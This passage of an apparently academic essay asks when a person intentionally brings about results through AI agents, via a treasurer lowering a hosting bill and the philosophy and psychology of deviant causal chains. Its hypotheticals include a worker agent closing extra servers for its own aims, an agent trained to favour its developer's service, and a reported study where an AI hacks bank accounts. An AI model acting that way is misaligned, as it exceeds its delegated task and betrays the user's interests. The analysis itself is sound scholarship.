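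Paul explains how later philosophers have developed this into a reply to the problem of deviance. On their view, a person's practical knowledge, such as "I am doing this in order to do that", unites a series of movements into one action instead of a mere collection of events. An accident lacks this knowledge, so it cannot imitate an intentional action. Mele's philosopher never thought of the shaking of his hand as a step towards distracting his commentator, so the shaking, the falling glass and the distraction do not form an action.

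The treasurer can know that she is lowering the bill while her agents are still working. She needs the invoice to know whether she has succeeded, but the Anscombean requirement applies only to what she is doing at the time. The requirement yields a plausible result in version (b), since she did not know that she was causing a fault. It is harder to meet in version (a), where she has to read the log to find out which servers the worker closed. An Anscombean could say that she intentionally lowered the bill but did not intentionally close those particular servers.

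Some philosophers doubt that an agent must be aware even of the result to bring it about intentionally. In an example Shepherd cites, Mele sends his daughter an email to make her laugh. He isn't aware of making her laugh when she opens it, but he does so intentionally. An Anscombean might answer that Mele knew what he was doing when he sent it. The same answer would apply to the treasurer, who may be asleep when her bill comes down.

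Paul objects that practical knowledge extends to side effects as well as aims. She adapts a pair of examples from Anscombe in which two gardeners pump water into a house's cistern. Both know that the water is poisoned and that the people inside will drink it. The first wants to kill them, while the second only wants to earn his pay. They move their arms in the same way, and each knows, without observing himself, that he is poisoning the household. But the poisoning is only a side effect of the second gardener's work, whereas it is the first gardener's aim. If practical knowledge alone determined what they did intentionally, both would have poisoned the household intentionally. Paul calls this problem "deviant formal causation", because the knowledge that is supposed to give an action its form gives the second gardener's action the wrong one.

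She considers three responses. The first is that the second gardener's practical reasoning went from pumping to filling the cistern to earning his pay, and left out the poison. But he knew about the poison when he decided what to do, so it is hard to justify leaving it out without already assuming that it was a side effect. The second is to look at what each gardener desired. But desires can be too narrow, since the second gardener needs only to make his employers believe he is doing his job, or too broad, since he might secretly enjoy the deaths and still do nothing in order to bring them about. The third is to accept, as Henry Sidgwick held, that people intend everything they foresee, but then the difference between the gardeners disappears.

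Paul proposes treating an intention as a practical commitment rather than a kind of knowledge. The commitment explains what a person would do if part of the plan were about to fail. If the household switched to bottled water, the first gardener would look for another way to poison them, while the second would keep pumping. She concludes that a causal theory can distinguish aims from side effects better than an Anscombean one can. She does not claim that Anscombeans could never solve the problem, or that anyone has solved the original problem of deviance for causal theories.

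Her test also distinguishes between two treasurers who both know that their request will lead to the loss of the charity's donor archive. One wants the archive gone because it contains evidence of missing donations. The other regrets the loss but wants to save the money. If the worker saved the $1,100 some other way and kept the archive, the first treasurer would send another request.

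## When the result depends on another agent's decision

Version (d) passes the sensitivity test, but the hosting company's sales agent could have refused to grant the discount. It isn't obvious that someone brings about a result intentionally when another agent has to decide to produce it.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using cases in which the second agent intervenes between the first agent's brain and muscles. Those cases are very different from one involving a hosting bill, but they have prompted the best-developed proposals available.

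### The neurophysiologist and the wires

In 1979 Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who can read a patient's intentions from his brain and decides to stimulate the patient's nerves so that his body moves exactly as he intends. If the patient intends to raise his left arm, it goes up, and the same is true of his right. Yet it seems that the patient does not raise his arm, because someone else decides whether it rises. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, reports widespread agreement that a person does not act intentionally when a second agent takes over in this way.

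Bishop compares this with a second case, in which an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves so that signals from the brain can reach the arm. This assistant is also acting intentionally, and the arm would stay still if he let go. But here the patient does seem to raise his own arm, while the assistant merely does the job of a missing piece of nerve.

Both are second-agent chains, which run through another agent's intentional actions. Bishop calls them "heteromesial". Peacocke rules them out by requiring that the chain from an intention to an action not run through another person's intentions. Myles Brand makes a similar assumption. He says that you can coax, order or even hypnotise someone into acting, but what they then do is their action alone.

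This rule gives the wrong result for the wires. Aguilar, in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, also finds it arbitrary. Causal theorists accept chains that run through nerves and wires, so they ought to explain what is wrong with a chain that runs through somebody's action. Saying that Peacocke's patient did raise his arm would avoid the problem, but Aguilar thinks intuition is too strongly against it.

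### Bishop's feedback condition

Bishop explains the difference between the two cases in terms of control. The assistant with the wires is part of the mechanism by which the patient controls his arm. The neurophysiologist pre-empts that control, because once the patient has formed his intention, the neurophysiologist decides what the patient's body does. Bishop holds that this is so even if the neurophysiologist has a policy of always matching the patient's intentions. At best, the patient has the kind of indirect control over his own arm that he might have over someone else's.

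Bishop makes this more precise by looking at feedback. Most movements take time, and people adjust them along the way using signals about the position of their limbs and the state of their muscles. Those signals reach the patient's brain in the wires case, but in Peacocke's case the neurophysiologist receives them, if anyone does.

Bishop presented the resulting definition as the "Final Breakthrough" in the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. According to it, a person performs a basic action if and only if:

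- the person has a basic intention to do it;
- having that intention causes behaviour of the type that the action involves;
- the causal mechanism between the two satisfies the sensitivity condition; and
- if the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to the person's own central mental processes "if to anyone's".

The last phrase allows reflex-like adjustments that never reach anyone's mind. It is meant to exclude mechanisms in which the signal goes to someone else's mind instead.

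### Aguilar's counterexamples

Aguilar changes Peacocke's case so that the neurophysiologist passes each feedback signal on to the patient's brain but still decides whether the arm moves. Bishop has already accepted that an assistant can carry signals from the brain to the arm, so it is hard to see how he could object to an assistant carrying feedback to the brain. He could also insist on the wording of his condition, but the example casts doubt on that wording.

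A natural way to repair the feedback condition is to ask who can act on the feedback instead of who receives it. The patient in the relay case learns where his arm is, but he can correct its position only if the neurophysiologist cooperates. This diagnosis seems right, but it relies on the notion of control that the feedback condition was supposed to explain.

Aguilar's other counterexample uses feedback from outside the body. People can guide a movement by watching it, so Aguilar imagines someone who tries to control his movements while mirrors show him false images of them. If the person ever moves as he intends, it is by accident. Yet his intention caused the movement, the mechanism is sensitive, and the feedback goes to his own brain. The set-up has a basis in real experiments. In 1963, T. I. Nielsen showed people someone else's hand moving in step with their own, and they believed it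 was theirs.

Bishop could answer by requiring the feedback to come from the movement itself. He would then have to explain when information comes from its apparent source, a question on which theories of knowledge face their own problems with deviant chains. But this example is less convincing than the first. If the movement matches the intention only by accident, a different intention might not have produced a matching movement, so it is doubtful that the mechanism was sensitive.

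### Why these verdicts do not carry over to delegation

All of these examples concern basic actions. The treasurer's basic actions are the movements of her fingers as she types and sends her request. No other agent intervenes between her intention and those movements, and the feedback from her fingers goes to her own brain. She has met all of Bishop's conditions before the assistant receives the request.

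The lower bill is a further result of those movements, and bringing it about is a non-basic action. People often perform non-basic actions with only indirect control over the result, as when a marksman hits a target. Aguilar makes a similar distinction in a footnote. In cases like the neurophysiologist's, the second agent is supposed to help produce the first agent's basic action. When one person gets another to do something, the chain begins with the first person's basic action and ends with the second person's.

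Peacocke's case becomes a case of delegation if the patient says "Please raise my arm" and the neurophysiologist then stimulates the same nerves as before. The patient still hasn't raised his arm, but he has intentionally had it raised. The neurophysiologist's decision no longer prevents the patient from bringing about the result intentionally, because the patient was counting on that decision.

So Peacocke's case cannot show that the treasurer failed to bring down her bill intentionally. The case would apply directly to her only if an AI system helped to produce her bodily movements or their equivalent. If she were paralysed, for example, and an implant read her intention to type and chose the keystrokes, we would have to ask whether she had sent the request herself.

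### What people can do through others

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, examines cases in which one person's act counts as something another person does. If I give someone power of attorney to sign the papers for my house, I sell the house when he signs them. According to Ludwig, his signature has this effect because I have authorised him and everyone involved in the sale accepts that it will count. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a landlord sells a property through an estate agent. A proxy can also have the authority to appoint further proxies, as when a legislature that represents the citizens delegates some of its decisions to committees. The treasurer's assistant, planning agent and worker form a similar chain.

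A principal does not intentionally do everything the proxy does. Ludwig imagines giving someone power of attorney over his investments and leaving the choices to her judgment. He counts as buying and selling whatever she buys and sells. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he does not intentionally make the particular trades. This supports a claim that an Anscombean could also make about version (a), that the treasurer intentionally lowered her bill without intentionally closing any particular server.

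Authorisation also matters. When a court appoints a guardian to manage a child's money, the guardian acts for the child, but we don't say the child buys and sells shares when the guardian does. If the hosting company assigned a cost-cutting agent to the charity's account without asking anyone at the charity, that agent would not be the treasurer's proxy, even if it saved her a lot of money.

Ludwig's account fits acts whose effect depends on people recognising them, such as signing, selling or cancelling a contract. But a server stops whether or not anyone recognises the authority of the worker closing it, so for acts like this we need a more general account of how someone can do one thing by means of another.

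Kelley (2022), in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action*, offers part of an answer. Her main example is Ananya, who has lost the normal use of her leg after a stroke and moves it with a remote control. She can set the speed, direction and path of a kick, but she can't adjust it after pressing the button. Kelley argues that Ananya still kicks intentionally, because control exercised beforehand can be enough. She makes the same point about a person who builds a contraption and presses a button to set off a distant bomb. If Kelley is right, the treasurer can act intentionally through her agents without supervising them while they work.

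But Kelley also thinks that my actions must be movements of mine. Suppose I could make either of us sneeze by pressing a button. My sneeze might then be my action, but I would merely have brought about yours. By the same reasoning, the worker's tool calls are not the treasurer's actions, no matter how exactly she specified them. Kelley also requires the button press to cause the movement non-deviantly, but leaves open what that involves. Kelley's account therefore helps describe what the treasurer did, but we cannot use it to determine whether the chain was deviant.

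Story, in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, rejects such sharp boundaries between agents. He argues that when your intentions and reasons guide and sustain what I do, some of my actions are attributable to you as well as to me. On that view, closing the servers might be partly the treasurer's action. Any full explanation of why the worker closed them must mention what she wanted, but that alone can't make the action partly hers. A driver may brake because a pedestrian wants to cross, and the braking is still only the driver's action. Story can reply that the pedestrian's intention does not guide the braking. The treasurer's case is less clear, because she may be asleep while the worker follows a planning agent's rewording of her request.

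### "I lowered the bill" and "I got it lowered"

Some of this disagreement is about verbs. Ludwig points out that many verbs apply only to someone who causes the result without another agent's help. For example, you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. Kelley notes that many other verbs mean little more than doing something to cause an event of a certain type, and suggests that "raising one's arm" may be one of them.

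Philosophers disagree about whether you kill someone when another agent intentionally does it for you. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) lists several who think you do not, including Davidson and Ludwig. He then asks whether Stalin didn't kill Trotsky, even though Ramón Mercader used the ice axe.

The meaning of "lower" is similarly uncertain. A tenant who talks her landlord into charging less can say "I got my rent down", and perhaps "I cut my rent by $100". But if someone asks who lowered the rent, the natural answer is the landlord. We might likewise hesitate to say that the treasurer lowered the bill in version (d), where the company changed its price.

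This hesitation is not evidence of deviance. A simple check is to replace "she lowered the bill" with "she got the bill lowered" and ask again whether she did so on purpose. If the objection disappears, it was about the verb. In version (b), where the credit was accidental, the objection remains, since the treasurer did not get the bill lowered on purpose either.

### Plans that rely on someone else's choice

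A second agent's free choice can be part of a plan. Blomberg compares two ways a man called Stringer might bring about the death of his enemy Mouzone. In one, Stringer shoots Mouzone, knowing that the shot has an 80% chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer truthfully tells a gunman named Omar that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

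Blomberg argues that Stringer is just as much to blame for the killing in the second case as in the first, though Omar is to blame for it too. His principle is that if someone is responsible for an act, they are also responsible for an outcome that they intended and foresaw, provided the act causes it in roughly the way they foresaw. Stringer foresaw that Omar would choose to kill, so the choice doesn't break the connection. (Anglo-American criminal law generally holds that such a choice does break it.)

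Some philosophers object that nothing can cause a free action. Blomberg answers that this would make it hard to understand ordinary acts like asking for directions, where one person's question leads another to reply intentionally. He adds that a cause can leave the outcome up to someone else. If Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote, Omar can decide whether the poison will kill Mouzone. If Omar withholds the antidote, Stringer's act has still caused the death.

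Blomberg's conclusion is about blame, but the same comparison helps with intentional action. Suppose that Davidson's gunman misses and, instead of stampeding the pigs, the shot alerts an old enemy of the victim, who finds him cowering behind a tree and decides to kill him. Like Stringer, the gunman has caused the death he intended, and has done so through another person's free choice. But only Stringer brought about the death on purpose, because only he was using the other man's choice as a means.

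### The verdict on version (d)

The sales agent has to learn the treasurer's target to grant exactly the discount she needs. The verdict depends on how it learns the target, which the description of version (d) does not specify.

Most likely, the worker wrote to the sales agent, explained that the charity could pay no more than $2,000, and asked for a lower price. Asking a supplier for a discount is an ordinary way to reduce a bill, so it falls within the latitude the treasurer left to her agents. She intentionally got the bill lowered. She didn't grant the discount, and it would be odd for her to say she had decided on it, but her plan never required her to set the price herself. The sales agent's power to refuse therefore doesn't pre-empt her control in the way the neurophysiologist pre-empts his patient's.

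The company's power to refuse does affect how much control she has. If the company turns down nine out of ten such requests, she was lucky to succeed, but Shepherd's reply about rare successes applies as long as the company considers every request in the same way. A fundraiser who writes to a hundred people and receives four donations has still raised that money on purpose.

Suppose instead that the sales agent acted first. It noticed that the worker was comparing prices at other companies, asked what price would keep the charity as a customer, and made an offer that the worker accepted. The treasurer still got her bill lowered intentionally, because her worker accepted the offer in order to meet her target. Neither she nor the worker needs to have planned for the offer.

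Now suppose the worker accidentally pasted the treasurer's instructions into a technical support form. The sales agent read them, concluded the charity might leave, and reduced the price to $1,900 without telling anyone. Nobody on the charity's side asked for the reduction or accepted it. If the treasurer's target had been $1,500, the sales agent would have reduced the price further, so this route passes the sensitivity test. But it is deviant for the same reason as the old enemy's killing. The treasurer's request led another agent to produce what she wanted, but neither she nor anyone working for her was using that agent's decision to get it.

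A defender of the sensitivity test might reply that her wishes settled the price, and that it shouldn't matter whether they reached the company through an email or a misplaced paste. The route would matter less if the leak were dependable and she knew about it. If she knew that the company read all its customers' support forms and always tried to meet their budgets, she could write her target in the form to get a discount, and she would then have got it intentionally. Without that knowledge, she has benefited from an accident that transmitted her wishes accurately.

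### How much the worker decides

The treasurer's own agents also make decisions, and how much they decide affects what she can claim to have done. Suppose she lists four servers to close and the worker closes those four. The worker does exactly what she intended, like the assistant with the wires, so she had those particular servers closed intentionally.

The worker could have refused, but if it dependably does as the treasurer asks, she has indirect control. Buckareff, drawing on Bishop, considers neuroscientists who have pledged always to help a person achieve his goals, whatever their own. He concludes that they would be like a reliable prosthetic. This is hard to reconcile with Bishop's remark that the neurophysiologist remains in charge even if he adopts a policy of matching the patient's intentions. The difference may be that a policy is easier to drop than a pledge. The treasurer doesn't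 need to settle this question, because indirect control is enough for her.

If the treasurer leaves the choice of servers to the worker, she is in the same position as Ludwig's investor. Ludwig also describes a club that decides to hire office staff and lets its president choose them. The president hires John Smith and Mary Jones. The club has hired them too, but it only intended to hire staff, and only the president intentionally hired Smith and Jones in particular. Similarly, the treasurer can say that she meant to have savings found, but that the worker chose which ones.

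A worker might also pursue an aim of its own. Suppose it has acquired the goal of having fewer servers to monitor, and the treasurer's request gives it access to the charity's account. It closes every server it can without taking down the donation page, and the bill falls to $1,900. It would have closed the same servers even if she had asked for an extra server. Her request gave the worker an opportunity, but its own aim determined what happened, so she did not intentionally get the bill lowered.

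A separate aim produces this result only if it takes over. An employee who cares only about his wages can still carry out his employer's plans perfectly well, provided that he has to carry them out to be paid. An investigator could check whether the worker's own aim took over by using Paul's way of telling aims from side effects, which is to ask what someone would do if part of the plan changed. The investigator could rerun the task and offer the worker a cheaper contract for the same number of servers. If the worker takes it and leaves the servers alone, it was working towards the treasurer's goal, but if it closes them anyway, it was working towards its own.

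Sometimes the worker acts on both aims. It might close three servers because the target required it and two more to reduce its own monitoring. In that case, the treasurer intentionally got the bill below $2,000, but the additional saving was the worker's doing. Closing the last two servers doesn't make the whole chain deviant.

### Devices that carry out their designer's intentions

Buckareff gives a reason to doubt that AI agents' lack of intentions would settle whether a chain running through them contains a second agent.

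Buckareff is responding to an argument by Derk Pereboom about free will. In one of Pereboom's cases, neuroscientists press a button just before a man called Plum starts to deliberate. This makes him reason more selfishly, and he decides to murder a woman called White as a result. Pereboom argues that Plum is not morally responsible, and that there is no relevant difference between Plum and an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine everything. Buckareff replies that they differ because the manipulated Plum does not even make the decision intentionally. Plum intends to make up his mind, but the process runs through the intentions of the neuroscientists, who ensure its outcome. Buckareff thinks this case has the same structure as Peacocke's.

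The second agent can pre-empt the first agent's control even when their intentions don't match exactly. In another of Buckareff's examples, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam. Mary, a neuroscientist, intends only that Maria donate to some famine relief organisation, and intervenes to make sure she does.

Buckareff then replaces the second agent with a device that a surgeon implants to carry out a patient's intentions when they align with the surgeon's own. The device isn't an agent, but Buckareff argues that when it intervenes, it undermines the patient's agency just as the surgeon would, because it is carrying out the surgeon's intentions. He contrasts it with a prosthetic that replaces damaged brain tissue and enables a person to make decisions. Those decisions remain the person's own because the prosthetic is integrated into the person and doesn't serve someone else's goal.

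This bears on AI agents because a developer might train a model to help users with most tasks but refuse certain requests. Such a model resembles the surgeon's device in one respect, since it carries out the user's intentions only when they are acceptable to the developer. If that were enough to pre-empt the user's control, nobody could do anything intentionally through such a model, even when it did exactly what they asked.

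Buckareff is not committed to that conclusion. His argument concerns interference in a person's own decisions and movements, and he thinks such interference undermines agency particularly when the person is not knowingly cooperating with the other agent. The treasurer knows that she is using someone else's product. The neuroscientists in Buckareff's example, moreover, intend a particular outcome and have the power to guarantee it. Pereboom observes that news of your team's loss can make you more selfish for a while without destroying your agency. Buckareff agrees, but replies that nobody in this case has intervened to produce a particular decision. Similarly, a developer that trains a model to be careful with customers' money has not arranged for one charity's bill to come to $1,900.

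Training also happens before the user makes a request, and in that respect it is closer to another of Pereboom's cases, in which neuroscientists create Plum with a tendency to reason selfishly and then leave him alone. Buckareff restricts his argument to direct manipulation and leaves open how to answer cases like this one.

A developer's aims could still affect whether someone intentionally brought about the result she requested. Suppose the company that trained the worker also sells hosting for $1,900 a month, and trained it to move customers there whenever it gets access to their accounts. The treasurer asks for a bill under $2,000 and the worker moves the website. If the worker would have moved it even when asked for a new logo, she did not get the bill lowered on purpose. If it moves only customers who want to save money, and only when the new price meets their target, she did get the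 bill lowered on purpose. She might still object that the worker favoured its developer, whose service she did not intentionally choose.

In this example, the verdict on the treasurer depends on how the worker would have responded to other requests. The verdict would be the same if the worker had picked up its preference for that hosting company by accident during training. Pereboom similarly argues that it would make no difference if a machine that nobody designed had manipulated Plum. That seems right about delegation, whether or not it is right about free will. The developer's intentions matter for judging what the developer did, and perhaps for how much blame it deserves, but they are not needed to explain why the treasurer lacked control.

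### Which verdicts depend on whether AI agents have intentions

Whether AI systems have intentions is disputed. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as agents without intentions. Gervais and Nay cite this description in *The Phantom Agent*, but argue that the law should ask when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Some of the verdicts above depend on this dispute more than others.

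Peacocke's rule excludes causal chains that run through another agent's intentions. If an AI system took the neurophysiologist's place, the rule would exclude the chain if the system had intentions, but not if it had none. The patient would have the same control over his arm in either case, which is another reason to doubt the rule.

Bishop's feedback condition has a similar weakness. If the AI system has no mental processes, the feedback does not return to anyone's mind, so the condition no longer gives us a reason to deny that the patient raised his arm. Buckareff's argument about devices can exclude the case only if the designer had suitable intentions. Bishop's underlying idea, that the second agent must not take over the first agent's control, avoids this problem because we can examine how a system responds without deciding whether it has a mind.

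Ludwig's account of proxies also depends on the dispute, because his proxies accept their role and act intentionally in it. If the worker can do neither, it is not the treasurer's proxy in his sense, and she is using it more like a standing order at her bank. People pay bills intentionally by standing order, so she could still lower the bill intentionally.

In version (d), the dispute mostly affects which verb to use. If the sales agent has no intentions, its decision is the output of a complicated pricing system. A treasurer whose worker gets a discount from that system is like a customer who enters a coupon code, and we would naturally say that she lowered the bill. If the sales agent does have intentions, we would more naturally say that she got the company to lower it. In both cases, she did so on purpose if her worker asked for the discount, but not on purpose if the sales agent found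 her target in a misdirected support form.

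## How people judge deviant chains and chains with AI in them

Philosophers test their accounts of deviance against cases such as the climber and the pigs, and they nearly all agree about those cases. But philosophers are a small and unusual group, and "intentionally" is an ordinary word, so psychologists have put similar stories to non-philosophers. More recently, they have added AI systems to the stories.

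Such experiments can show how people use phrases like "on purpose" and what raises or lowers the blame they assign, but not whether their verdicts are right. If most people said that the gunman killed his victim intentionally, philosophers might have misunderstood the ordinary concept. Or people might be using "intentionally" in a second sense, or mainly trying to convey how wicked the gunman was. Follow-up questions can help to separate these possibilities.

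Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Nichols and Knobe studied whether people think anyone can be morally responsible if earlier events determine everything we do. Participants overwhelmingly said no when the question was abstract, but came much closer to saying yes when it stirred their emotions. This difference suggests caution about applying results from stories of murder to a hosting bill, though it doesn't tell us which reaction to trust.

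### Less blame for an unusual route

In 2003 the psychologists David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Paul Bloom published four studies of deviant chains, using cases adapted from Chisholm, who devised the case of the driver and his uncle. Participants gave the people in these cases less blame, or less praise if the outcome was good, than people whose plans worked normally. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw cite this as evidence that the severity of moral judgments depends partly on how deviant the chain is, independently of the person's intention and how bad the outcome is.

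Pizarro and his co-authors concluded from the fourth study that the discount comes from gut feelings about right and wrong rather than deliberation. The discount could still be correct, since philosophers' verdict on the pigs also began as an intuition, and most of them have kept it after decades of reflection. But anyone who defends a test of deviance by appealing to ordinary judgment should know that people might judge differently if they thought for longer.

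Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, reviews evidence that praise usually depends less on intent than blame does. People blame someone much less when a harmful outcome seems to have been beyond that person's control, but their praise for a helpful outcome does not fall in the same way. So the charity's board might warmly thank the treasurer for the accidental credit in version (b), even if its members would excuse her for an equally accidental loss. Their thanks would be poor evidence that they thought she had lowered the bill on purpose.

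### From a ricochet to a boy throwing a vase

Paulo Sousa and Colin Holbrook found in earlier work that people judge mildly deviant chains differently depending on what is at stake. In their story, John fires a gun for the first time. His hand slips and the shot goes wild, but the bullet bounces off a rock and hits what he was aiming at. Most participants denied that he hit the target intentionally when it was a bull's-eye in a contest, but the great majority said that he did when it was his aunt's heart.

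Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, tested how far this difference would stretch. Each of 306 Americans read one of ten stories. In half of them, Sam wants to upset his neighbour by shooting a vase that the neighbour inherited from his grandmother. In the others, Fred needs to break a vase to win a game. Both men shoot wildly, and the vase breaks by one of five routes:

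1. The bullet bounces off a rock and hits the vase.
2. The bullet bursts a car's tyre, the car hits a post, the post breaks a branch off a tree, and the branch lands on the vase.
3. The branch sets a log rolling, which launches an old mousetrap, which startles a squirrel, which bumps into the vase.
4. A dog chases the squirrel around for several minutes, slips, and bumps into the vase.
5. A boy chases the squirrel, loses sight of it, and throws the vase in frustration.

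Participants rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame Sam or credit Fred deserved, whether it sounded right to say he broke the vase, and whether it sounded right to say he broke it intentionally. All three ratings fell as the routes grew stranger, with blame and credit falling least. Across the five routes, participants rated "intentionally" 1.74 points higher for Sam than for Fred, and the difference was statistically significant for each of the first four. On the fifth route, with the boy, the ratings for Sam and Fred did not differ significantly for breaking the vase or for breaking it intentionally, but Sam still got far more blame than Fred got credit.

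Sousa and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that "intentional action" has two meanings. The "naïve" concept counts an action as intentional if the person intended to do it. The "composite" concept also requires the action to have followed the person's plan. Participants' comments fit both. One wrote that Sam "intended to break the vase and succeeded", while another wrote that Fred "didn't mean to break the vase with a ricochet". Blame depends mostly on bad intentions, so a story about wrongdoing brings the naïve concept to mind. In a game, many people also care about skill, which makes the plan matter more.

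The composite concept resembles the philosophers' test of whether the route to an outcome matched the plan. Someone who uses the naïve concept could say that the treasurer lowered her bill intentionally even in version (b), because she wanted a lower bill and her request got her one. If Sousa and colleagues are right, that person and a philosopher may agree about everything that happened and disagree only about what "intentionally" means. But the naïve concept can't be used to distinguish carrying out a plan from being lucky, which is the distinction the tests for deviance are about.

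The result for the boy suggests that another person's choice matters more to people than a long series of accidents. Several participants said that he, not Sam or Fred, had broken the vase. However, only about 30 people read each story, and the difference between Sam and Fred may have shrunk rather than vanished. The data are compatible with a two-point gap on "intentionally", and the overall analysis found no reliable sign that the gap depended on the route. The boy also appears at the end of the longest story, so Sousa and colleagues suggest putting him earlier in the chain to test whether his choice alone makes the difference.

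### Whether the wish to blame shapes the verdict

Another explanation is that people decide Sam is a bad man and then look for reasons to blame him. Alicke and Rose defend a general theory of this kind in *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance*. On their theory, people judging an event consider whether someone acted purposely, how far that person caused the outcome, and whether they foresaw both the outcome and how it would come about. But people also react at once to the person's character and motives. If that reaction is negative, they interpret the evidence about the person's control to support the blame they already want to assign. Alicke and Rose expect this to matter most when the evidence is ambiguous.

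They use "causal deviance" broadly, to include failed attempts and unwanted side effects. In one of their examples, a jealous husband shoots at a shape under the bedclothes, thinking it is his rival, and hits a pillow. They predict that people will think he came closer to murder than a man who does the same thing with a more sympathetic motive, and that people will blame someone more for remote consequences if they disapprove of that person's motive. If these predictions are right, a board that already distrusted the treasurer would be readier to say she was behind the loss of the donor archive in version (c).

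In one of their experiments, a man driving to see his dying mother stops on the way, either to help the victims of a car accident or to sell a friend some drugs. In one version, the stop makes him arrive just after she has died. In the other, she dies as he sets out, so the stop makes no difference. Participants blamed the drug dealer more, and considered him more of a cause, when he would otherwise have arrived in time. Their ratings of the man who helped the victims did not depend on whether he would otherwise have arrived in time.

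This is good evidence that moral evaluation affects judgments about causes, but it is less clear that a wish to blame explains the effect. It is reasonable to treat a delay as more important when it changed the outcome. The strange part of the result concerns the helper, whose stop delayed him just as surely as the dealer's stop delayed the dealer. Participants may have been looking for a way to excuse the helper.

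Other findings fit the theory badly. Phillips and Shaw describe an experiment by Fiery Cushman (2008) about people who try to cause harm and fail. Participants assigned more punishment when no harm occurred than when an independent cause produced the harm anyway. The other cause seems to have drawn their attention away from the would-be attacker. If participants had been looking for reasons to blame him, one would expect the victim's injury to give them another. Cushman and Young (2011) also argue that many patterns in moral judgment come from nonmoral judgments about cause and intention. On that view, people condemn harm used as a means more than harm as a side effect because they consider it more intentional, which reverses the order that Alicke and Rose propose.

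Sousa and colleagues object that their participants were reasoning coherently. Participants who denied that Sam had broken the vase tended to deny that he had broken it intentionally, as logic requires. There is also no agreed standard of correct use from which the other participants departed. After controlling for whether participants thought the man broke the vase at all, Sousa and colleagues report that ratings of blame and credit accounted for the remaining difference between Sam and Fred on "intentionally", which they take to support their own account.

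That analysis can't show which of the two theories is right. Both predict that blame and intentionality will rise together, and the study measured blame without varying it separately. Participants also rated blame for Sam but credit for Fred, which are different things even on the same scale. The boy's story is better evidence, because blame for Sam stayed high while the difference on "intentionally" became harder to detect. Alicke and Rose could reply that the wish to blame affects judgments only when the facts are ambiguous, and in this story the boy plainly broke the vase. A better experiment would keep the act and the causal route the same and change only how much participants disliked the person.

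### When someone further back planned it

In Alicke and Rose's experiments, people judge someone by that person's own conduct and motives. Manipulation raises the separate question of whether one person's intentions can change how much responsibility people assign to someone else further along the chain.

Phillips and Shaw gave 78 participants a story about a government that destroys its country's farm machinery and food stores. In one version it does so on purpose, so that hungry industrial workers will attack a neighbouring country. In the other it does so by accident during an economic programme. In both versions, the workers face the same shortage, hear that a village has food, raid it and kill innocent people, knowing nothing of the government's intentions. Yet participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid, with an average rating of 4.35 compared with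 5.32. The gap was about six-tenths of the typical spread of the ratings (an effect size of 0.62), which falls between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8).

In the second experiment, all 334 participants read about the scheming government, but the workers raided either the village it intended or one on the opposite side of the country. Blame for the workers was 3.89 when they followed the plan and 4.27 when they departed from it. This effect was small, at 0.22, and only just statistically significant. Blame for the government was almost the same in both versions, so participants were not simply dividing a fixed amount of blame. Phillips and Shaw conclude from three further experiments that people see the third party as controlling the agent when the agent does exactly what the third party intended. They also conclude that neither a redistribution of blame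 nor a belief that the agent had fewer options explains the effect.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation have this effect. In one of their stories, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee below. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he does so by knocking over the table, as the tourist planned. In other versions, a pigeon dropping a nut replaces the tourist, or a dog knocking over the table replaces the businessman. The first experiment, with 480 participants, compared full manipulation with causes that had no intentions. Six more experiments each changed one feature, such as whether the first person acted intentionally, foresaw the second person's action, or intended it to cause the death.

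Murray and Lombrozo found that manipulation reduced the manipulated person's perceived responsibility most when it bypassed their reasoning, for example by implanting a desire. Arranging someone's surroundings so that they will choose to do something is not bypassing. Neither is an ordinary request, because it works through the recipient's reasoning. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect people to excuse an intermediary merely because somebody asked it to do something.

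Ordinary judgment seems to depart from Pereboom's claim that an undesigned machine would excuse Plum just as well. Murray and Lombrozo report that Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's cases and found that a brain tumour lowered the responsibility people assigned significantly less than manipulation by an intentional agent did. So people might excuse an AI agent more readily if its developer had deliberately given it a harmful tendency than if the tendency had arisen by accident in training. This need not change the verdict on what the treasurer did on purpose.

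Intermediaries can also reduce how much people blame the person at the start of the chain. Phillips and Shaw cite several experiments that found this for selfish acts, even when the person knew what the intermediary would do and had involved them for that reason. If the same holds for machines, people who cheat through an AI agent, as many of Köbis and colleagues' participants did, may be blamed less for it.

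### Who set the goal and who chose the means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of causal chains that include an AI system, with participants from Britain and the United States. In each story, an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, or gets a man to do so, and the losses run to millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the outcome, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee what would happen. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

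In the first study, with 50 participants, a user, Henry Brown, had asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the AI an average causality rating of 80 and Henry 42, an effect size of 0.78. Their average blame ratings were 78 for the AI and 45 for Henry, an effect size of 0.66. Where one participant rated both parties, the effect size is the average gap between the two ratings relative to how much that gap varied. In their written explanations, participants mentioned intent and foreseeability most often, followed by autonomy and norm-breaking.

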